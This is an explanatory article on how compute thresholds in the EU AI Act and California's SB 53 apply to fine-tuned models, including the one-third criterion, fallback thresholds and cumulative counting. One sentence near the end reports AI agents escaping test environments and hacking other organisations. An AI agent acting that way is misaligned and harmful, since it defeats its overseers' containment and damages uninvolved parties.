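# Fine-tuning compute and regulatory training-compute thresholds

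## What do compute thresholds measure, and where does fine-tuning come in?

A compute threshold in an AI law is a number of arithmetic operations. If training a model takes more operations than that, its developer has extra duties. The EU AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, as did the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023. Thresholds are easiest to apply to a company that trains a large model from scratch. Many developers instead fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, usually with far less computation than the original training took. Whether the law applies to them depends on how much computation they use and whether the law also counts the computation someone else used to train the original model.

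### Counting operations

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer runs text through the model to predict each next token, a calculation called the forward pass. It then compares the predictions with the actual text and works back through the model to find how to change each weight to reduce the error, which is called the backward pass. After each batch of text, the computer adjusts all the weights slightly and starts on the next batch.

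One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 10^20 FLOP.

There are two standard ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the model and its data. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, derives it as follows. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass has two jobs in every layer of the network: to work out how the error depends on the layer's weights, and how it depends on the layer's input, so that the calculation can move on to the layer before. Each job costs about as much as the forward pass,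 which makes another 4 FLOP. The weight update itself costs little, because developers do it once for a large batch. With P parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × P × D

This holds for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parallel blocks. For these models, P is the number of active parameters, those used for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, takes about as much compute per token as a dense model with 20 billion parameters.

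The second estimate starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so utilisation is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database. Both formulas appear in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The Commission accepts any method accurate to within 30%.

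### One training run, worked both ways

Apertus is a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The smaller one is dense and has 8 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

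*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, has the same figure for a Llama model from Meta with the same size and token count.

For the hardware estimate, the Apertus team reports a speed of 6,960 tokens per second per chip, so 15 trillion tokens take about 600,000 chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, which Epoch AI suggests for large language models when the true figure is unknown, the result is 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 11% below the first estimate. At 50%, it would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the numbers.

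A follow-up run allows a tighter check because Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) published both its chip-hours (about 225,000) and its utilisation (27 to 30%) in *Apertus 1.5*. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on another 4 trillion tokens. The hardware formula gives about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the first formula, 6 × P × D, gives 1.9 × 10^23. Most of the gap probably comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, which the first formula leaves out. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, also left attention out because it was usually less than 10% of the total for the models of that time.

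The omission is more serious with long texts. In a final stage, the Apertus 1.5 team trained on sequences of 262,144 tokens, and the speeds they logged imply about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 48 billion under the shortcut. The stage was short, so the difference hardly changes the total, but the shortcut would underestimate the compute for a fine-tune that consisted mostly of such sequences by a factor of about five. The European Commission says in a footnote that the shortcut is safe if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. This run passes that test easily despite the fivefold error on long sequences, so the test is a weak safeguard.

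Conventions for counting operations also differ. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) puts the original 8-billion-parameter run at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the figure above. Every entry in its cost table is about half of what the standard formula yields, which suggests that the table counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation. Chip makers usually count them as two, and so does the Commission's formula. This factor of two can determine whether a model near a legal threshold exceeds it.

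The table below gives one example for each power of ten. The GPT-3 and PaLM figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and Epoch AI estimated the figures for the Transformer, GPT-4 and Grok-3. The two chip rows assume a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 30% utilisation.

| Order of magnitude (FLOP) | Example | Legal line at this power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | One data-centre AI chip running for six minutes (1 × 10^17) | |
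| 10^18 | The original Transformer, 2017 (7 × 10^18) | |
| 10^19 | One data-centre AI chip running for a day (2.6 × 10^19) | |
| 10^20 | GPT-3, smallest version, 125 million parameters (2.3 × 10^20) | |
| 10^21 | GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters (2.4 × 10^21) | |
| 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters (2.3 × 10^22) | |
| 10^23 | GPT-3, full version, 175 billion parameters (3.1 × 10^23) | EU: general-purpose AI model |
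| 10^24 | Google's PaLM, 540 billion parameters (2.5 × 10^24) | |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | EU: systemic-risk model |
| 10^26 | xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) | California: SB 53 |

The lower EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps identify general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's category for broadly capable models. The threshold is not in the Act. The Commission chose it after estimating the compute of eight models, most with one to four billion parameters, at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It is only an indication, and it applies to models that can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess is not a GPAI model even at 10^24 FLOP. Providers of GPAI models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a GPAI model has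 capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and it counts as a systemic-risk model unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Developers train a modern model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns most of its knowledge of language and the world from trillions of tokens of general text and code. Continued pretraining extends this to another large body of data, often to add a language, a subject or the ability to handle longer inputs. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring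 answers more likely. Each answer, or each sequence of actions if the model works as an agent, is called a rollout. Generating rollouts takes additional forward passes, which the 6 × P × D shortcut does not cover.

Apertus 1.5 went through all of these stages. Xu and colleagues started from the finished weights of the first Apertus and continued pretraining with text, images and audio. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and RL on tasks with checkable answers, and finally trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The same project owned the model throughout, but the legal questions are harder when someone else carries out the later stages.

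Somebody else can take over at any stage if the weights are open, meaning the developer has published them for download. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of open-weight models often reveal little about their training data beyond the number of tokens, but that number is what a compute estimate needs. Some companies keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers. It may then be unclear who has modified the model, and the Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor.

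The base model is the model a developer starts from, and an adaptation is any further training of it. The lightest common method is adapter fine-tuning, of which LoRA is the best-known form. The developer trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model's weights fixed. Full-parameter fine-tuning changes all the weights. Outside developers can also use continued pretraining and RL, which can take far more compute than an ordinary fine-tune, given enough data or rollouts. Writing better instructions for a model or connecting it to a database adds nothing to its training compute, because neither involves training.

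### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers want to reach the models that could do the most damage, but they cannot measure potential damage directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the property that deserves scrutiny and what can be measured in practice. Compute is practical because developers have to reserve chips long before a large run, so they can work out the total before training begins. They can test the model's abilities only later. The European Commission expects developers to estimate compute in advance, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed requiring notification when a developer commits the resources for pretraining.

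Compute is also fairly easy to estimate, as the Apertus example shows, and it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that outsiders can verify compute.

The third reason is that compute roughly tracks capability. Epoch AI fitted curves relating benchmark scores to training compute, leaving out one model at a time, and estimated the missing model's compute from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The relationship is real, but loose compared with a legal threshold set at an exact number. It also holds only among models of similar efficiency. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra computation while they answer. Because the method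 compares whole models, it gives little guidance on how a small amount of extra training changes a finished one.

Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites some who support them, some who reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and others who would use them only with more direct measures. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. *Beyond Training* (2026) defends the thresholds as a first screen for models that may be highly capable, which seems the most reasonable view of what they can do.

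### Whose compute counts

For a fine-tuner, the threshold's value matters less than which compute the law counts. A rule can count only the added compute, meaning what the fine-tuner used, or it can count cumulative training compute, which also includes the compute used to train any weights the fine-tuner started from.

Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Full-parameter fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If only the fine-tuning compute counts, it is less than a four-thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the original training compute counts too, the model exceeded the threshold before fine-tuning began, and even the smallest adaptation produces a model above it.

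Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the training compute of the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, at 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold. An adaptation using another 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the original training compute, would bring the cumulative count to the threshold. Counted alone, the same adaptation would reach only a third of it.

The EU uses both added and cumulative compute. The European Commission compares the compute added by fine-tuning with a third of the base model's training compute when it decides whether the fine-tuner has become the provider of a new model. To decide whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, it counts cumulative compute, including the compute used to produce any weights the developer took from an earlier model.

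## When does EU law treat a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model?

The AI Act's duties for GPAI models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a GPAI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, free or for a fee. A company that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and sells access to the result fits part of this definition, but someone else did most of the development. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, states that developers may fine-tune models "into new models", but no article explains when this happens. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains how the Commission tried to fill this gap with its guidelines of July 2025.

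The guidelines (C(2025) 5045) use the term downstream modifier for someone who modifies a GPAI model and is neither its original provider nor acting for that provider. A modifier has provider duties only if it also places the modified model on the market. The European Commission counts offering downloads, an API (a connection through which other software uses the model) or a chatbot as placing the model on the market. It also counts internal use that is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights. A bank that fine-tunes a model to help decide on loans could therefore be covered even if it doesn't sell the model.

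### The status of the base model

A modifier first has to know whether its base model is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. Training compute above 10^23 FLOP is only an indication that it is, and a model below that threshold still counts if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

The threshold was ten times lower in the draft the Commission put out for consultation in April 2025. The Commission had based the draft partly on models that universities and non-profits trained for research, and later decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

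The modifier also needs to know whether the base is a systemic-risk model. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk has more legal force because it is in Article 51(2) of the Act itself, and a provider whose model exceeds it bears the burden of proof. The provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The comparison is with the best models at the time, so rebuttal should become easier for providers of models just above 10^25 FLOP as the leading models improve. The Commission does not accept the argument that a model is harmless because the provider has added safeguards, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its case. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

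### The one-third criterion

A modifier becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is hard to judge, especially in advance, so the European Commission treats using more than a third of the base model's training compute as an indication of such a change. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS treats significant change as the core test and the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb.

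The Commission gives several reasons for this criterion. It expects that so much training will change a model enough that regulators and companies building on it will need new documentation. The training will probably also use a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions. The Commission adds that if the base is a systemic-risk model, its original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would affect the risks. These reasons support having a threshold but do not explain why it should be a third rather than a tenth or a half, and the Commission offers no measurements to support the figure.

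It does explain why the threshold is a fraction. Suppose a developer trained a model with P parameters on D tokens, and a modifier then trains all of its parameters on another M tokens. By the standard formula, the modification's share of the original compute is

(6 × P × M) / (6 × P × D) = M / D

Because the number of parameters cancels out, full-parameter training meets the criterion if the modifier uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The threshold would be 5 trillion tokens for the smaller Apertus model, which the Swiss team trained on 15 trillion, and about 5.2 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, although that model is fifty times larger.

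The April 2025 draft had a fixed threshold instead. According to *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a modification would have created a new model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the GPAI threshold proposed at the time. A modifier would have reached that with about 69 billion tokens on the Apertus model but with only 1.4 billion on Llama 3.1 405B. The final version treats the two models alike and sets a far higher threshold for both. For Llama, it rose from about 3.3 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four thousand times as much.

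For the largest models, a modification can use more compute than the Act's systemic-risk threshold for an entire model and still fall below the fraction. For example, an outside developer could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B without becoming a provider under the criterion.

Estimation errors can also decide the result. If the original compute and the modification compute are each uncertain by the 30% that the Commission allows, a reported share of 25% could be anywhere between 13% and 46%. Apertus 1.5, for example, was trained on 4 trillion additional tokens, which is 27% of the original 15 trillion. But estimating both runs from chip-hours, and assuming 30% utilisation for the original run, gives a share of about 34%. An outside developer who had done the same work could have landed on either side of the threshold, depending on the method. The Commission expects providers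 to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, but it does not require them to use the same method to estimate the original compute and the modification compute.

The compute counted in each half depends on the type of model. For an ordinary GPAI model, the Commission counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, it uses the broader cumulative count, which also includes compute used for purposes such as generating private synthetic training data. The difference matters most for reinforcement learning, where generating rollouts can take much of the compute.

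The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking. It says in its questions and answers on the guidelines that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The 2026 Composer models from the coding company Cursor are the leading candidates so far for meeting the criterion.

### If the base model's compute is unknown

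The criterion requires a figure for the base model's training compute, which many developers do not publish, and the Act does not necessarily help fine-tuners obtain it. Providers of GPAI models must give information about the computational resources they used to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, if it asks. The Commission's list of what they must tell companies that build on their models includes items such as intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, but not compute.

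A modifier who cannot be expected to know the base model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, has to use a fallback threshold. The fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the base is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other GPAI model.

The table compares the two methods for four models whose compute is known or has a published estimate. The fallback column shows what would apply if a modifier could not find or estimate the compute.

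| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third of it | Fallback threshold | One third ÷ fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 7 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 46 |

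Not knowing the base model's training compute hurts a modifier most when that compute is just below 10^25 FLOP, because the modifier's threshold could then drop by a factor of almost a hundred. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, a full-parameter fine-tune would reach the fallback threshold with about 79 billion tokens, compared with more than 5 trillion under the ordinary criterion. Because the fallback is a fixed number of operations, a larger model reaches it with less data, which was also the problem with the April 2025 draft.

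A modifier therefore has good reason to try to estimate the base model's training compute. This is often possible for an open-weight model, since anyone can count the parameters and many developers publish the number of training tokens. It is harder if the developer has kept the token count secret. The right fallback then depends on whether the base is a systemic-risk model, and determining that usually requires the same missing token count.

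In rare cases the fallback threshold is higher than a third of the original model's actual training compute. For example, if the Commission designated a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP as a systemic-risk model, a third of its compute would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Who does the training

These rules apply only to downstream actors. If the original provider continues to train its own model, the European Commission considers the result the same model, however much compute the provider adds and whatever it names the new version. The model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run and includes everything the provider, or someone acting for it, later does to the model. Under the April 2025 draft, a provider could have created a new model by fine-tuning its own. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text,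 confirms that the final threshold applies only to downstream actors.

The Commission's reason for the change is that companies make many small changes to a model after release, and sometimes large ones, and it is hard to say which of them should produce a legally separate model. Treating all descendants of one pretraining run as the same model at least gives the provider certainty. It can also postpone the provider's duties, because models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that a version released today may still benefit from the later deadline if it descends from an older pretraining run.

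The provider still has to keep its documentation up to date and track the model's cumulative training compute. If the Apertus team trained its 70-billion-parameter model past a total of 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would still treat it as the same model, but the team would have to notify the Commission.

It can be unclear who is training a model when a customer fine-tunes it through an API. The customer chooses the data and pays for the training but never receives the weights. The European Commission's emphasis on control over the weights suggests that the company holding them would usually count as the modifier, in which case there would be no new model. However, the Commission mentions this factor only in a footnote and wants to assess each case separately. It also considers the contract between the parties when deciding under whose authority someone trained a model.

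A company can become a provider without doing any training. If a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded its model from the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. The one-third criterion doesn't apply in this case. A fine-tuner therefore needs to check the licence of its base model as well as how much compute it uses.

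### What the modifier must do

A modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties if the base is an ordinary GPAI model and the modified version stays below the systemic-risk threshold. It must document its changes, but it can add them to the existing documentation and need not reconstruct how someone else trained the base model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data cover only the data it used itself. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

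Modifiers who release their model under a free and open-source licence do not need the technical documentation or the representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. For the Commission to treat the model as open source, the modifier must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify.

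The duties are much heavier if the base is a systemic-risk model. Once the modifier has become a provider, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The modifier then has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider for the whole model, not just for the modification. This makes sense because one can hardly test a change for dangerous capabilities separately from the model that contains it. There is also no open-source exemption.

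The modifier also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding a third of the base model's compute, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how it was calculated. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A modifier can argue in the notification, on the same terms as any other provider, that its model does not present systemic risks.

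Under the one-third criterion, anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the provider duties at once when their additional training compute reaches the threshold. A company that modifies Llama 3.1 405B has none of these duties under the criterion if it uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of additional training, but has all of them if it uses 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A fine-tuner treated as a provider may have to comply sooner than the developer of the base model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so it has until August 2027 to comply for that model. But *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that the rules already seem to apply to a third party that has significantly modified such an older model since 2 August 2025.

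A modifier that stays below the threshold can still have obligations under other parts of the Act. If it builds its model into an AI system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, the separate rules for AI systems can apply regardless of training compute.

### An unsettled case

Suppose one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2.6 × 10^24. The modification falls just below the one-third criterion, which is 2.67 × 10^24 for this model. But the compute behind reused weights counts toward the cumulative total, so the modified model is above the systemic-risk threshold at 1.06 × 10^25. The Commission has no specific rule for this situation. The base model was not a systemic-risk model, and the Commission's section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only base models that already were.

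One can argue that nobody has systemic-risk duties here. The Act requires a model's provider to notify the Commission. The modifying company is not a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer's model never passed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's questions and answers support this view, since they say that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than that third.

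The contrary argument is that the Act's 10^25 threshold is binding law, while the one-third criterion is only an indication in non-binding guidelines. The criterion is meant to indicate a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If a modification moves a model into the class that the Act presumes to be as capable as the most advanced models, that is arguably a significant change in systemic risk, whatever share of the compute it used. The modifier would then be a provider and would have to notify.

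The second argument is more convincing for a modification as large as this one, but it works less well for small ones. If the base model had taken 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modification of just over 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the original compute, would cross the threshold. It would be strange to call that a significant change just because the base model was already close to the threshold.

The problem is confined to a narrow range of base models. With a base compute of B, the largest modification that does not exceed one third brings the total to

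B + B/3 = 4B/3

Adding a third to a base model's training compute takes the total past 10^25 FLOP only if the base model used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap therefore affects base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, any modification that takes the total past 10^25 FLOP also uses more than a third of the original compute. For example, an outsider who took the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model past 10^25 FLOP would have become a provider before reaching that total.

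Measurement error makes the case even harder. With a 30% margin, a base model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The modification would be well over a third of the base model's compute at the lower end, while at the upper end the base model would have been a systemic-risk model from the start. A company in this position would do well to contact the AI Office before training, as the Office encourages.

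The guidelines also don't cover repeated modifications. If a company adds 30% to a base model's compute, releases the result and later adds another 30%, each step is below the one-third threshold but the two together are well above it. The Commission counts all of an original provider's work on a model as one continuous process. Adding up a modifier's work would be consistent with that approach, but the Commission has not said that modifiers should do so.

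### The rules in 2026

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules for GPAI models and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission's guidelines on GPAI models are dated 18 July 2025 on their official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which lists no revised version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July 2026, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. Everything it describes, including the 10^23 threshold and the open-source exemptions, is already in the 2025 text, so the July 2026 date is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025. The April date is harder to explain. In July 2025 the Commission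 formally approved only the content of a draft, so it could have adopted the final text in April 2026, but the publication page does not mention this. There is no sign that the one-third criterion or the fallback thresholds changed.

The 10^25 threshold also appears to be unchanged. The Commission can adjust it through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation adopted under powers in the main law, and is meant to do so when technology makes this necessary. Neither the Commission's guidance nor Mayer Brown's update mentions such an act. Mayer Brown also doesn't list a change to the threshold among the effects of the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026. If the Commission did raise the threshold, the fallback for modifiers of systemic-risk models would rise too, because the guidelines define it as a third of the current threshold. The 10^23 threshold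 is easier to change, because the Commission only has to revise its own guidelines.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, which would include many fine-tuners. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers extend to companies based outside the EU, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

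The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Its first prominent cases do not involve fine-tuning. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, although officially it was still assessing the companies' replies. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because of its exemption for research.

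A fine-tuner's customers could also bring it to the Commission's attention. Companies that build AI systems on a GPAI model can complain if they think its provider has broken the rules, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. Once a fine-tuner becomes a provider, its customers can use the same procedure against it.

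## How do other laws and proposed treaties count fine-tuning compute?

Outside the EU, most laws with a compute threshold set it at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These laws have no equivalent of the EU's one-third criterion. They explicitly count fine-tuning toward the total, but most don't specify whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also count the compute used to train the original.

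### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the total includes compute from the original training run and any that the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material changes to an existing model.

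The duties depend on the company's size. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report lists basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

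A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It also has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments. Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The revenue can come from any business, so a large bank or airline would meet the revenue threshold.

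### Is a fine-tuner a "frontier developer"?

Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^19 FLOP, which takes one data-centre chip less than half a day. The fine-tuned model is still a frontier model because its compute total includes the original training run, but it is less clear whether the company is now a frontier developer.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the cumulative reading, the original run counts toward the fine-tuner's total, because the definition refers back to the rule for counting a model's compute. Anyone who fine-tunes a model above 10^26 FLOP is then a frontier developer. On the other reading, only the compute that the person used counts, so almost no fine-tuner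 would be covered. The company in the example used a ten-millionth of the threshold.

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Curl (2025) thinks the statute seems to support the cumulative reading because its definition of a frontier model covers several stages of training. But the definition of a frontier developer adds a condition about what "the person has used", and there would be little reason to include it if everyone who trained a frontier model were a frontier developer.

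A defender of the cumulative reading could reply that the condition is meant to cover a company that has started a large run but has not yet reached 10^26 FLOP. That purpose explains the words "intends to use", but not why the legislature also wrote "has used".

Other parts of the law also support the narrower reading. In its findings, the legislature said that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that their models might later need additional legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition so that it covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier". A company that spends half a day fine-tuning a downloaded model is not at the frontier in any ordinary sense. The narrower reading is probably better, although no court has decided the matter.

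Both readings lead to awkward results. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, and that model was above the threshold, the cumulative reading could make Airbnb a large frontier developer. Airbnb might not know this, and the state would have the same difficulty, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen.

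Curl worries that if only the fine-tuner's own compute counts, application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could avoid the law by building on open-weight models. These companies could then offer products with capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. The concern is strongest for companies that do a lot of additional training, as Cursor has done for its Composer models.

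Under the cumulative reading, a two-person start-up that released a fine-tuned version of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. But it wouldn't face SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large frontier developers.

A company that fine-tunes a model only for its own staff would not need to publish the report, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, told CIO Dive that companies fine-tuning large models in-house may have direct obligations, such as hiring third-party auditors or reporting incidents. Incident reporting could apply on the cumulative reading, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. Large developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors.

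Some critics have the opposite worry, that the original developer could be liable for what others do to its model. The commentary *More on SB 53* proposes a sentence saying that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for the original developer. The enacted law has no such sentence, but it places the duty to publish a report on a developer that deploys a modified model. If an unaffiliated third party modifies and releases the model, the original developer has not deployed the modified version.

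### A middle course, and California's review

Curl proposes counting a model's cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He admits that it is also ambiguous. Cursor, for example, sells a coding tool but also trains models on a large scale, so officials would have to decide when product development becomes AI development.

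He suggests that the Department of Technology could make this change, but the law only lets the department recommend new definitions to the legislature, as a committee analysis for the California State Assembly confirms. The legislature would have to pass another law to change them.

In its recommendations, the department has to consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The cumulative reading does badly on the first criterion because a fine-tuner may not know the base model's compute. A test based on the fine-tuner's own compute is easier for the company to apply, but outsiders would still find it hard to check. Curl's proposal makes coverage more sensible but the test less exact.

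California's official guidance has not settled the question. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page repeats the definitions without explaining how they apply to fine-tuners. The department accepted public comments until June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports listed none as filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

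### Does the dispute matter yet?

The two readings give different results only if someone can fine-tune a model that is already above 10^26 FLOP, or close enough for the fine-tuning to push it over. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a fine-tuner would have to add 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Meta used to train the model, to reach the threshold under the cumulative reading.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. One with 50 billion active parameters would need

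10^26 / (6 × 50 × 10^9) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 tokens

to reach the threshold through pretraining. That is about 330 trillion tokens, more than twenty times what the Swiss team used for Apertus. Open-weight models of this kind are therefore probably still below 10^26 FLOP, though undisclosed training data and large amounts of reinforcement learning make it hard to be certain.

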